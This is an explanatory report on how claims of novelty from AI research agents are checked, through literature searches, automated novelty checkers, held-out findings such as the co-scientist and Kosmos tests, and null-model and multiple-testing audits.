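Coverage matters for novelty in one respect, because an agent that has missed much of the literature is less able to judge what is new. DeepResearch Bench II, a successor to the original benchmark, scores reports against 9,430 yes-or-no criteria taken from articles by experts. *DRBench Pro* (2026) collects published results for six agents on the part of this benchmark that measures how much of the experts' information a report includes. The best result was 40%, from OpenAI's o3 agent. The agent may have found some of the missing 60%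 but left it out of its report.

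## Searching for earlier work

Calling a finding new means claiming that it isn't already in the literature. One matching paper is enough to refute that claim, as happened when some AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős turned out to have been published already. No search can prove the claim, but a search that finds nothing is stronger evidence the more likely it was to find a matching paper if one existed.

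### How to search for a claim

The searcher begins by stating the finding exactly, because nobody can tell whether an earlier paper matches a vague claim. In the invented finding that slowing wind turbines at night protects migrating bats but does little for resident ones, "protects" could mean fewer carcasses or a stable population, and "does little" could mean that deaths fall by 5% or by 30%.

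Next, the searcher splits the claim into a problem, a mechanism and a result, because separate papers may cover each part. Here the problem is that turbines kill bats. The mechanism might be that migrating bats pass through when the wind is at speeds where operators slow the blades. The result is that deaths fall more among migrating species.

Each part of the claim needs several searches in different words. Engineers may write "curtailment", "feathering" or "raising the cut-in speed" instead of "slowing", and a biologist may name a species without using "migrating". Other fields need a search too, since ornithologists may have found the same pattern in birds. Checking the references of the closest papers, and the later papers that cite them, helps because it doesn't depend on guessing the right words.

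*Comprehensive Systematic and Scoping Review Searches and AI Tools* (Wills, 2026) describes further precautions taken by professional searchers for health reviews. They have a colleague review a draft search before they translate its syntax and subject headings from one database to another.

The choice of database can matter as much as the wording. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) searched for "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. Web of Science, which searches titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results, while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183. A search of abstracts will not find earlier evidence on migrating bats if that evidence appears only in one row of a table.

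An empty result also means different things in different tools. A traditional database returns every record that contains the search terms, so zero results means that none of its records contain them. Tay (2026), in *The Return of the Hit Count in academic AI search?*, warns against reading the counts in newer AI search tools the same way.

Finally, the searcher compares the closest papers with the claim and states which parts of it are still new. Suppose the search on bats finds three documents. The first, a trial, found fewer deaths but counted all species together, so it does not make the claim any less new. The second, a review, predicts a bigger benefit for migrating species but does not test this. The third is a thesis whose appendix lists deaths by species before and after the change, but does not discuss the difference.

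The idea was in the review and the evidence was in the thesis, but nobody had put them together. This leaves the smaller claim that published counts support a difference someone had already predicted. If the searcher also records the databases, search terms and date, other people can see where nobody has looked yet.

### Experts who were told to look for copying

Reviewers rarely search this thoroughly. In most of the expert ratings of AI ideas, they scored novelty alongside several other qualities, often from memory. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead asked 13 experts in natural language processing to presume that an AI-written research document had copied earlier work, and to find the source.

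The study covered 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them, on topics the experts knew well, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and code released by Si and colleagues. The other 14 were examples that developers had published to show what their systems could do. Four were proposals from Si and colleagues, and ten were whole papers written by a system called The AI Scientist.

Experts scored each document from 1 to 5 for its similarity to earlier work. A 5 meant the whole method matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A 4 meant a significant part of the method combined two or three earlier papers without credit. When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the researchers who wrote the earlier papers and adjusted the score to reflect their replies.

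Those researchers confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. Seven of the 12 were direct copies. The published examples did worse than the fresh proposals: five of 14 were confirmed, compared with seven of 36. Including six more cases in which the researchers could not be reached brings the total to 36%.

The true figure for this sample is probably in between. Judging by the counts, source authors replied for 18 documents and lowered the score below 4 for six of them. If they had upheld the six unconfirmed cases at the same rate, the total would be about 32%.

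One of the copies was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a proposal that Si and colleagues had published as an example. It described measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". A 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun had already described the same method using the standard term, a weighted adjacency matrix, which records how strongly the items in a network are connected. Lin and colleagues confirmed the match. According to Gupta and Pruthi, the reviewers in the original study had missed it.

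Experts who are told to find copying may see it where there is only a resemblance. Asking the source authors corrects some of this bias, but they may also be quick to recognise their own work in someone else's. A more serious gap is that the experts received no human-written proposals, so nobody knows how many of those would have been scored 4 or 5 by experts looking for copying.

Gupta and Pruthi call the copied documents plagiarised. That may be the wrong word if the model arrived at a method independently, but the method still isn't new. The main advantage of their design is that others can check its evidence.

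### Why automatic checks miss copies

The copied proposals had already passed an automatic novelty check. In the system built by Si and colleagues, a language model writes queries for Semantic Scholar, a search engine for scientific papers, until it has collected 100 papers or completed ten rounds. It picks the ten most relevant papers and compares each with the proposal. The check discards only about 1% of proposals.

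To find out where checks for earlier work fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers, then tested whether language models could detect the copies.

| What the model had to work with | Copies detected by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Copies detected by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The copy and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The copy and a Semantic Scholar search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
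| The copy alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models usually recognised a copy when they were given the source, so the main difficulty was finding the source. If they recognised copies equally well when the source came from a search, the search must have found it about 58% of the time for Claude and 77% for GPT-4o. The academic search system OpenScholar and the plagiarism detector Turnitin detected none of the 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi gave them.

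Each copy came from a single paper, which should make it easier to trace than a mixture of several. But every proposal in the test was a copy, so the results don't show how often these methods would mistake an original idea for a copy.

### OpenNovelty and NoveltyScope

Newer checkers search more widely and show their evidence. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking conference submissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first extracts the paper's general task and up to three claimed contributions. It describes the task in the field's usual terms instead of names the paper has invented, which should help with cases like the "resonance graph". It then writes one query and two rewordings of it for the task and for each contribution.

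In one example, 12 queries returned 2,328 results, which the software filtered to 73 papers. The model compares the full text of the submission with up to ten papers per contribution, one at a time. It labels each earlier paper as able to refute the claim to novelty, unable to refute it, or unclear. A refutation must include matching quotations from both papers, and a separate program checks that the quotations appear in them.

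If the program can't verify the quotations, it changes the verdict to "cannot refute". Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because they consider a false accusation more harmful than a missed match. They also use "cannot refute" for partial overlaps, so a reader who sees that label might assume the earlier paper is quite different when it may contain part of the idea.

OpenNovelty has other limits that matter for research reports. It leaves out contributions that are purely experimental results, so it would check a new method for counting bats but not a finding about them. It cannot reliably compare equations, and it ignores figures. It also depends on one search engine, which may lack very recent or non-English papers.

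Zhang and colleagues ran the system on more than 500 conference submissions and published the results. They say it can find related papers that a submission's authors may have overlooked. When they described the system, they had not yet measured how many of the relevant papers it finds or how often its verdicts match those of experts, but they planned to do both.

Tian and Liang (2026), in *NoveltyScope*, tested their checker against expert scores, but it searches only a prepared collection of 1,167 papers. For each query, it ranks the papers' titles and abstracts once by shared words and once by closeness of meaning. A paper at position r in a ranking gets 1/(60 + r) points, and the checker adds up each paper's points from both rankings over all the queries. For a single query, a paper that comes first in both rankings gets 2/61, or about 0.033, while one that comes first in one and 30th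 in the other gets about 0.028.

After comparing the papers, a language model plays four roles. A "Prosecutor" argues that the work overlaps with earlier papers, a "Defender" argues that it differs, and a "Judge" gives a novelty score from 1 to 5. A "Critic" can then ask the Judge to reconsider once. The instructions forbid treating a lack of refutation as evidence that the work is new.

Tian and Liang tested this on 50 papers, ten at each of the five levels. The scores were off by an average of 1.26 points with one language model and 1.16 with another. A single prompt without the four roles was off by 1.48 and 1.22. These errors are large, since a program that gave every paper a 3 would have been off by (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2)/5 = 1.20 points on the same sample. The checker might still separate old ideas from new ones better than that program could, but we can't tell because Tian and Liang do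 not report results for each level.

The expert scores came from a benchmark of 1,381 research ideas. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) used that benchmark to test language models directly. The models judged novelty poorly and tended to avoid the highest and lowest scores, yet their written reasons closely resembled those of the experts. A model's sensible explanation of why an idea is new is therefore weak evidence that its judgment is right.

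The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes a checker that did better, matching expert labels 81% of the time. The test covered only 32 ideas, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 91%. A checker can also agree with experts and still be wrong, since both can miss the same earlier paper.

### How much AI search tools find

A more direct test is to give a tool a question for which someone already has a list of the relevant studies. René Bekkers of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam did this in autumn 2026 with fifteen AI literature tools. The list contained 48 replications (studies that repeat an earlier one to see whether its result holds) in research on charitable giving. Finding replications is close to the task of a novelty search, which is to find out whether anyone has tested something before.

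The best of the fifteen tools, Google Scholar Labs, found about a third of the relevant papers, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track. Most, including Perplexity, found fewer than ten. All fifteen together found only half, and longer prompts with explanations and examples did not help. Up to 70% of the results from Elsevier's LeapSpace were false positives.

Al Kalbani and colleagues got a similar result in a different field. Their list contained 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume. In July and August 2026, they gave the same prompt to three commercial deep research products and two coding agents, which run on the user's own computer.

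| Tool | Articles found, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Codex (coding agent) | 42 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 |
| Claude Code (coding agent) | 15 |
| Claude's Research mode | 7 |
| All five together | 57 |

Gemini's score may be too low because it reported 35 articles but named only 16. Most of the 102 articles mention the plume only in passing, and missing one of those would seldom matter to a novelty claim. But 18 discuss it substantially, and those are the most likely to contain an earlier version of an idea about it. The tools found between 4 and 12 of these 18, so even the best tool missed a third.

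The agents missed many articles because they lacked access to them. After one of the researchers logged in to a university library, Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. Before the login, Claude Code found none of the 11 articles in American Meteorological Society journals because the society's website blocked it, although those journals are free to read after a year. Older articles in the magazine *Weather* were available only as scanned images, which text searches could not match.

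Repeating a search with an AI tool may give different results. *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (Kudelka, 2026) compared four AI tools with a librarian's search over 16 runs. When the prompts were in ordinary language, the tools' results overlapped little with the librarian's, and they changed from run to run. Precise queries using operators such as AND and OR gave more traceable records but did not make the results stable. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of findings about such tools, reports that results from the research assistant Elicit also vary between repeated searches, and that Elicit misses more relevant studies than completed professional searches do.

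### Whether an agent can certify its own idea

An agent with search tools like these cannot prove that its own idea is new. By the same formula used for an expert's memory, if half the ideas in a batch are old and the agent's search has a 50% chance of finding the single paper that published each old idea, an empty result raises the chance that an idea is new from 50% to only 67%.

An agent is more likely to discover that an idea is already published when many papers contain it, because finding any one of them is enough. If each paper has an independent 50% chance of turning up, a search will find at least one of three papers 88% of the time, and at least one of ten almost always. A tool that misses half the literature can therefore be good at recognising well-known ideas. It is most likely to miss an idea that someone published only once, long ago or in another field.

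It is also too optimistic to assume that the agent misses each paper independently. If a journal's website blocks the agent, it misses every paper there, so five earlier papers in that journal are no easier to find than one. Those missing papers may be why the agent thought the idea was new. Having someone with library access search a different database is more useful than repeating the search with the same tools.

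Human reviewers also miss earlier work, as the "resonance graph" shows. The tests of AI tools do not prove that people would do better, because both tests used lists compiled by people as the answer key, and people score 100% by definition against their own list. If human searches are unreliable, more human claims of novelty are open to doubt, but an agent's claims are no safer. Agents also produce more ideas to check. A researcher may propose a few in a year, while an agent can generate thousands on one topic, and someone has to search for earlier work on each one that looks promising.

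An old idea can often be useful in a new field. A method that protects birds at airports might also work for bats at wind farms, and its age would not matter to the operators. On the five-point scale that Tian and Liang used, applying a known approach in a new context earns a 3, "somewhat novel". In such cases the agent should name the original field and claim only the transfer as new, after searching for earlier examples of that transfer.

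Finding the source can also save time, because earlier work often includes a test of the idea. Anyone interested in the "resonance graph" could read in the 2023 paper how well the method had performed, instead of spending weeks on experiments.

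## Comparison with findings the agent could not have read

A literature search can show that an agent's claim is old, but not whether the agent could have worked it out without help. To test that, researchers use a held-out finding, a result that the agent could not have read. They give the agent the question or the data behind the result and see whether it reaches the same conclusion.

Suppose a team has found, but not yet published, that slowing wind turbines protects migrating bats more than resident ones. To test whether an agent can predict this result from the literature, the team could ask it which species should benefit most. To test whether the agent can find the pattern in data, the team could give it the raw carcass counts. Researchers gave Google's AI co-scientist a test of the first kind and Kosmos three of the second.

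### The co-scientist and the bacterial islands

The co-scientist's question was about phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a protein shell, called a capsid, around its DNA, and many phages have a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A tail can attach only to certain bacteria, so most phages can infect only one species or even one strain.

Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called phage-inducible chromosomal islands, exploit this machinery. When a "helper" phage activates an island, the island copies itself and travels to new bacteria in particles made at least partly of phage proteins. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had found nearly identical islands of one type in different species. One appeared in seven species from five genera, which was puzzling because phage tails are selective.

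*Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the group's answer. These islands build their own capsids, which can leave the cell without tails and then pick up spare tails from phages that infect other species. The researchers mixed tailless capsids from the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* with tails from *E. coli* phages and tested which bacteria the island could enter. The hybrid particles could carry the island's DNA into different species, depending on the tail.

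According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, this work took most of a decade. When Google asked the group to test the co-scientist, the researchers chose a question they had already investigated, as Penadés explains in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. They asked it how the islands could spread across species and gave it public background information, but not their unpublished results. The system took about two days, according to 张's *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (*Science and Technology Daily*, 2026).

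The agent's top-ranked hypothesis was that the islands hijack tails from diverse phages to reach more hosts. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that this matched the mechanism found in the experiments. They also assessed the next four hypotheses. In an interview quoted in *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, a blog post on the test, Penadés said that all four made sense and that his group had never considered one of them.

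### Had earlier papers given the answer away?

Critics of the test point to a paper the group had published two years earlier, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023), which showed that these islands carry the genes for their own capsids but none for tails. If an island needs only a tail, using tails from other species' phages is a natural explanation for why it is found in many species. The question also contained a clue, the name "capsid-forming", which the 2023 paper had introduced for these islands.

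The group's own account supports this objection. He et al. write that, before the experiments, they had hypothesised that the capsids might join tails from phages other than the helper. Experts had therefore reached the same idea by reasoning from earlier findings. Comparing the co-scientist's two days with the group's decade is misleading, because much of the group's work was testing the idea.

The other side can reply that the 2023 paper left out an important step. In Alqurainy and colleagues' experiments, the tails came from the helper phage that had activated the island. The missing step was the idea that capsids could leave the cell and join tails made by phages of another species.

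According to *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, Gottweis and colleagues also gave seven other AI systems, including OpenAI's deep research agent and DeepSeek-R1, the same information as the co-scientist, and none suggested an interaction between capsids and tails. If the published papers had made the answer obvious, at least one system should probably have found it. But those systems ran for minutes rather than days, and seven failures don't rule out a fair chance of success. If each system had a one in three chance of proposing the idea, all seven would miss it about 6% of the time.

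The co-scientist seems to have made a real but short inference. It resembles Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, an unpublished conclusion drawn from published findings. The comparison between the system's output and the researchers' finding is also fairly loose. According to the blog post, the system's "hypotheses" read more like research directions, and a broad direction is easier to match than an exact prediction. The people who judged the match already knew the answer, so they may have read more into the wording than someone who didn't.

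### Kosmos and the cooled brains

The Kosmos tests began with datasets, the first of which came from an unpublished study by Kamal and colleagues, who had activated neurons that regulate body temperature in mice. They let six of the mice cool, kept five warm, and used another six as controls. Only the cooled mice had smaller brain injuries and kept their motor abilities. To find out why, the researchers measured small molecules in whole brains 30 minutes after activating the neurons.

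Kosmos received the same measurements as the human researchers and reached the same main conclusion, that the cooled brains were probably saving energy by recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Nine of its 15 highest-ranked molecules were also in the original study's top 15. Its estimates of how much its top 15 molecules changed correlated closely with the original study's, with an R² of 0.998.

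R² is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line relationship with another set accounts for, so 0.998 is almost perfect agreement. But both sets came from the same mice, so anyone who correctly calculated the average change in each molecule would get nearly the same values. The agreement shows that Kosmos handled the data properly, but not that it had an insight.

The overlap in the top 15 is slightly better evidence of ability, because a ranking depends on choices about how to rescale and test the data. If there had been 200 molecules to choose from, two random lists of 15 would share only about one. The best evidence is that Kosmos picked out recycling as the explanation, although its objective was already to find a metabolic one.

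Kosmos went beyond the human study when it concluded that the cells were not making new building blocks from scratch, which its data could not settle. Kamal and colleagues had not tested that possibility, so their study could not settle it either. A held-out finding can confirm only the part of a report that overlaps with it, so anything the agent adds, including any new insight, needs a separate check.

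### Solar cells and neural wiring

The second dataset recorded conditions while perovskite solar cells were being made. These cells contain a crystal that is very sensitive to its surroundings. Kosmos found that humidity during the heating step had the largest effect on efficiency, and that cells tended to fail above about 60 grams of water per cubic metre of air. Both results agreed with a 2025 preprint by Liu and colleagues, who had collected the data. Kosmos also found that the cells' current fell as solvent vapour increased, which the researchers had not reported but later confirmed.

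The third test used eight maps of neural wiring from five species. A preprint by Piazza and colleagues had found that the number of connections per neuron follows a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve, and that the number of synapses rises regularly with a neuron's length. Kosmos reproduced both results, though it found the second in only seven of the eight datasets. It also suggested that multiplicative growth might produce these patterns, which was the preprint's third conclusion.

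The details agreed less well than in the mouse study. For the number of connections, the averages of the curves Kosmos fitted correlated at only 0.46 with the published averages, even after the researchers excluded some impossible values. In another analysis, Kosmos used an overly strict test and wrongly concluded that the distributions differed between species.

This test also carried the greatest risk of leakage, where the answer or a strong hint of it reaches the agent through its training data, its searches or the prompt. Piazza and colleagues had posted their preprint in February 2025, so Kosmos could have found it online, and its models might have been trained on it. Mitchener and colleagues checked that the literature agent had not opened the preprint. They then reran Kosmos with models whose training data ended before the preprint appeared, and it again reproduced the first two results.

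The rerun is a good control because a model cannot have been trained on a paper that did not exist when its training ended. But the rerun does not rule out all leakage, because an agent can find the result in a news article or a later paper that cites the preprint, without opening the preprint. Blocking everything published after a chosen date would be safer than checking only for the preprint.

### What a clean test needs

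A clean test uses a result that became public only after the model's training cutoff, prevents the agent from finding it by searching, and uses a prompt that does not favour the right answer. Earlier papers should not contain strong hints of the result, and the researchers should report every hypothesis the agent offered, not just the one that matched. None of the tests here clearly meets all of these conditions.

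| Condition | Bacterial islands | Cooled brains | Neural wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result later than training | Yes, unpublished | Yes, unpublished | Only in the rerun |
| Result out of reach of searches | Yes, unpublished | Yes, unpublished | No, but the agent did not open the preprint |
| Neutral prompt | Called the islands "capsid-forming" | Asked for metabolic changes | Asked for universal principles |
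| No strong hints in earlier papers | Disputed | Papers linked recycling to cold and lack of oxygen | Standard models predicted a different distribution |
| All hypotheses counted | Top five assessed | Three or four reports per run | Three or four reports per run |

Neutral prompts are hard to write because the people writing them usually know the answer. In the neural wiring test, the researchers gave Kosmos data that they had already reduced to a few measures, such as wire length and number of connections. Piazza and colleagues had found their patterns in those same measures. A scientist starting from the raw maps would first have had to decide what to measure.

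It would be better for someone who doesn't know the result to write the prompt. The team could also write down in advance what would count as a match. For the bats, "migrating species benefit more than resident ones" would count, while "the benefit varies between species" would not.

### Counting the guesses

An agent that offers many hypotheses can match a finding by luck. If each hypothesis independently has probability p of matching, the chance of at least one match among n is

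1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an agent makes 20 independent guesses, each with a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the researchers then described only the correct guess, it would look like a remarkable prediction, even though the agent's guesses are wrong 19 times out of 20 on average.

The guesses are rarely independent. If the 20 hypotheses are variations on four ideas, each with a 5% chance, the chance of a hit falls to about 19%. The chance therefore depends on the number of distinct ideas. Distinct ideas made up only a small fraction of the list from the agent that Si and colleagues tested.

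This objection is weaker when the agent ranked the matching hypothesis first, as it did with the bacterial islands. If each hypothesis has a 5% chance of being right, adding more to the list doesn't improve the chance that the top one is right. Only a ranking that is good at finding right answers can do that, and the agent deserves credit for such a ranking.

But running more tests also makes a lucky match more likely. If ten laboratories each put one question to the system, and its top answer has a 5% chance of matching by luck each time, there is a 40% chance that at least one laboratory will have a match to report. The same problem arises when Kosmos's makers run it several times on one objective.

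### Tests on larger sets of findings

Testing an agent on many held-out findings, rather than one, would give a useful estimate of its success rate. One match in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%. If the agent's first answers matched the held-out findings on 30 of 100 questions, its true rate on similar questions would probably be between 22% and 40%.

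Two 2026 studies, one by Bao and colleagues and one by Chen, Zhao and Cohan, used a similar design in which models were given the starting points of real papers and asked for ideas. But their main results concern the kinds of ideas models propose and how scientists rate those ideas, not how often a model reaches a particular paper's finding. The second study does suggest that models often pursue different ideas from the human authors.

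Leakage is harder to control at this scale because nobody can inspect thousands of prompts by hand. A similarity filter like the one Bao and colleagues used can screen the prompts but not what an agent finds online.

A success rate should also be compared with a baseline. Journals publish mostly positive results, so a program that always predicts success can score well. If 80 of 100 held-out studies found that a treatment worked, that program would be right 80% of the time, and a score of 82% would be little evidence that an agent can predict findings. The score of specialists who answer the same questions without seeing the results would be a more demanding baseline.

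### Why rediscovery does not add knowledge

An agent that reaches a held-out finding shows something about its own abilities but adds little to what people know about bacteria or brains, because somebody already had the result. Repeating an analysis can catch an error in the original calculation, but Kosmos analyzed data from the same mice as Kamal and colleagues. If those mice were unusual, both analyses would be wrong in the same way.

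Before the experiments, the hypothesis that the islands take tails from other species' phages was one plausible explanation among several. It became a finding when He and colleagues mixed the capsids and tails. Even if the co-scientist had proposed it first, it would not have been knowledge until then. 张 reports that Tiago Costa, who worked on both papers, compared using the AI to starting a 100-metre race at the 30-metre mark.

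Rediscovery is useful mainly as a reason to take the agent's next idea more seriously, and it is a stronger reason when the next question resembles the test. Researchers choose held-out questions that they know have an answer, and they often supply data that they know contain it. A scientist with an open question doesn't know either of these things, and an agent will usually propose an explanation even when the data contain nothing of interest. Its success rate could therefore be much lower on open questions than on the test.

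In the bacterial test, the idea most likely to add knowledge was the one Penadés's group had never considered. The group had no unpublished result to compare it with, so they began working on the idea in the laboratory.

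## Tests on new data and in the laboratory

A truly new claim has no held-out finding to check it against, so people have to test the claim itself. They can first check whether chance could have produced the same result in the data the agent used. A fresh dataset is a harder test, and a laboratory experiment can also show whether one thing causes another.

### Three claims about radiation

A null model simulates the results expected if the claimed effect did not exist. Suppose an agent reports that fewer bats died on nights when turbines ran slowly. A researcher could shuffle the labels "slow" and "normal" among the nights 10,000 times and recalculate the difference in deaths each time. If 3,000 of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the empirical p-value is 0.3 and the claim has little support.

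Nusrat and Nusrat, who did not help build Kosmos, used null models to audit three claims that Kosmos had generated from public radiation datasets (*When AI Does Science*, 2025).

The first claim was that the activity of DNA-repair genes before radiation predicts how strongly a cell responds through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. In four cell lines, Nusrat and Nusrat compared the average activity of the five repair genes Kosmos had named with the rise in activity of nine genes that p53 controls. The rank correlation was −0.40, so lines with more active repair genes showed a weak tendency to respond less. When they repeated the calculation with 10,000 random sets of five genes, 75.6% gave a correlation at least that strong in either direction (p = 0.756).

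Four cell lines were too few to settle the question. Four items can fall in 24 different orders, and 18 of those (75%) give a rank correlation of at least 0.40 in one direction or the other, which almost exactly matches the simulation. Two of the 24 give a perfect correlation, so even a perfect result would occur by chance 8% of the time and miss the usual 5% threshold. It is more accurate to say that these data could not have supported the claim than to call it false, as Nusrat and Nusrat do.

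The second claim was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, before radiation predicts how breast cancer cells react to it. Using a dataset of 16 cell lines, Nusrat and Nusrat sorted the 250 genes whose response varied most between lines into three clusters. They scored each line on the cluster that radiation suppressed and the cluster that it activated. OGT had a correlation of 0.23 with the score for the suppressed cluster, and 34.1% of 10,000 random genes did at least as well. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 with the score for the activated cluster, which only 0.39% of random genes matched (p = 0.0039).

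CDO1 is the audit's one clear success, but the strength of this result depends on how Kosmos found the gene. Of the 10,000 random genes, 39 (0.39%) did as well or better. If Kosmos scanned thousands of genes for the strongest correlation, it was bound to find one this extreme, and a fair null model would have to simulate the whole scan. If it considered only a few genes that earlier papers had suggested, the result is much stronger. Nusrat and Nusrat think the literature may have guided Kosmos to CDO1.

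The third claim was that the average activity of 12 genes in a prostate tumour predicts how soon the cancer returns after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. In 248 patients, this signature had a concordance index of 0.613. The index measures how often the patient with the higher score relapses first, so guessing would give 0.5. Only 1.66% of 5,000 random 12-gene signatures did as well. Each extra unit of score multiplied the relapse rate by 2.46 (the hazard ratio), but 37.4% of the random signatures had an effect at least as large.

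Nusrat and Nusrat call this result ambiguous. They suspect that the signature partly tracks how fast tumour cells divide, as many random gene sets do. If so, Kosmos found a known signal and gave it a new name.

The audit ran five tests. Dividing the 5% threshold by five to correct for this gives 1%, which CDO1 passes and the prostate signature does not. All five tests also reused the data in which Kosmos had found its patterns, so any quirk of those 16 cell lines or 248 patients would affect both Kosmos's analysis and the audit. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge this and say independent data or experiments would be better.

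### How many false positives to expect

If each of the 166 analyses in an average Kosmos run tested one effect that did not exist at the 0.05 level, about eight (166 × 0.05 = 8.3) would give false positives. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^166, or 99.98%. The real number of false positives could be lower, because some of the effects exist, or higher, because a single analysis can run dozens of tests.

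The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 166 tests, a result would need a p-value below 0.0003. This keeps the chance of even one false positive under 5%, but it also throws out many real effects. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with 0.05·k/166, which is 0.0003 for the first and 0.003 for the tenth. The researcher accepts the result with the largest p-value that is below its limit, and every result with a smaller p-value. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should then be false.

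Both corrections require a count of everything the agent tried, including analyses its reports leave out. A test on new data doesn't require this count if the researcher tests only the claim the agent has already made. If the researcher tested eight false positives this way, once each at the 0.05 level, an average of 0.4 would pass.

### Four findings that Kosmos's makers call new

Besides the three results that Kosmos reproduced, Mitchener and colleagues present four discoveries that they say add something new to the literature. The evidence for those four varies widely.

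The statistically strongest finding is that higher blood levels of the protein SOD2 probably reduce scarring of the heart muscle. Kosmos reached it using Mendelian randomization, a method that treats inherited gene variants as a natural experiment. Because people inherit variants at random, researchers can compare those whose variants raise the level of a protein with everyone else, somewhat as in a clinical trial. The p-value was about 4 × 10⁻¹³, far below the threshold of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, which was corrected for about 1,400 tests.

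A human analysis of the same data found a similar effect (−0.258, compared with −0.231 for Kosmos). An earlier study had already reported a correlation between SOD2 and scarring, so the new part is the evidence that one causes the other. The scientists had told Kosmos which methods and software to use. Kosmos also proposed that a particular variant disrupts a binding site on the SOD2 messenger RNA, but prediction databases showed no such site there.

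For type 2 diabetes, Kosmos chose its own method. It invented a score to rank 7,925 gene variants:

score = P × (1 + c + e).

P is the probability that the variant itself affects the risk of diabetes. The term c counts how many of three kinds of data agree with the proposed effect, and e adds at most two points for evidence that the variant disrupts a binding site for a regulatory protein. The variant rs9379084, which protects against diabetes, scored 6.0, the maximum possible score.

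Kosmos then looked for the regulatory protein responsible. The variant might affect the binding of 12 such proteins, and Kosmos checked whether any of them controls unusually many of the five genes nearby. The only significant match was ATF3, with p = 0.042, and it rested on two of the five genes. A second database record for ATF3 gave p = 0.31. If 0.042 is uncorrected and the 12 tests were independent, the chance of at least one result that good is 1 − 0.958^12, or 40%. A Bonferroni correction would have required 0.004. The record behind the significant match also came from a blood cell line, while the proposed mechanism operates in the pancreas.

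Other databases support part of the explanation. One predicts that the stretch of DNA around the variant regulates a nearby gene called SSR1, and another shows that SSR1 is the only gene in the area whose predicted activity is significantly associated with diabetes. SSR1 is therefore a reasonable candidate, but the link to ATF3 still depends on the weak result.

The third finding came from the brains of ten people with Alzheimer's disease. Researchers had measured proteins in small pools of neurons and ordered the pools by how much tau protein had built up in them. Kosmos averaged the levels of ten proteins from the material that surrounds cells and found that they declined faster after a certain point (p = 0.017). This point came slightly after tau became detectable, which suggests that the loss follows the build-up of tau. But this order is an inference from tissue collected after death,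 not from following neurons over time. In a separate published dataset, the genes for these proteins were also less active in neurons with tau tangles, which confirms the decline but not its timing.

### The ageing neurons

Mitchener and colleagues single out the last finding as one the people who collected the data had missed. It concerns neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where tau tends to build up first. Kosmos had to explain why these neurons are vulnerable, using data on gene activity in the brains of mice aged 6 to 28 months.

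Kosmos first found that the gene Atp10a was more active in entorhinal neurons than in more resilient ones, but became less active with age. Atp10a codes for a flippase, an enzyme that keeps certain fat molecules on the inner side of the cell membrane. Kosmos then checked whether other flippases made up for the loss, and found that the activity of nine others had also declined. It therefore proposed that ageing neurons expose a fat called phosphatidylserine, which acts as an "eat me" signal to microglia, the brain's immune cells. In line with this, genes that microglia use to engulf other cells had become more active.

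The team then had Edison Scientific's own data-analysis agent test the claim. All five runs on the original data supported it, as did all five on an independent mouse dataset, though the changes there were smaller. On data from human brains in early Alzheimer's disease, four of five runs supported it. The independent mouse data and the human data are valuable because a quirk of the original mice could not explain the same pattern in them. Repeated runs on one dataset add much less evidence because they all analyse the same data. The prompt also included the claim, which may have biased the agent towards agreeing.

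A null model would help here too. If activity falls with age in most of a neuron's genes, a fall in all ten flippases is not very surprising. If half of all genes declined independently, all ten genes in a random set would decline in about one set in 1,000. If 80% declined, this would happen in about one set in nine. A researcher could estimate how often this happens by drawing random sets of ten genes from the same neurons.

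Even a perfect statistical result would not establish the mechanism, because the datasets record gene activity, while the claim is about a fat on the surface of neurons and microglia eating those neurons. Researchers would have to measure the exposed fat in old and young mice, then restore the flippases and see whether more neurons survive.

### A null model for a whole agent

Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) built a similar control into their test of *OpenScientist*, an open-source agent for biomedical data. They posted the evaluation as a preprint in March 2026, and *Nature Medicine* published it in November. Several of them, including Roberts, had also worked on the Kosmos paper.

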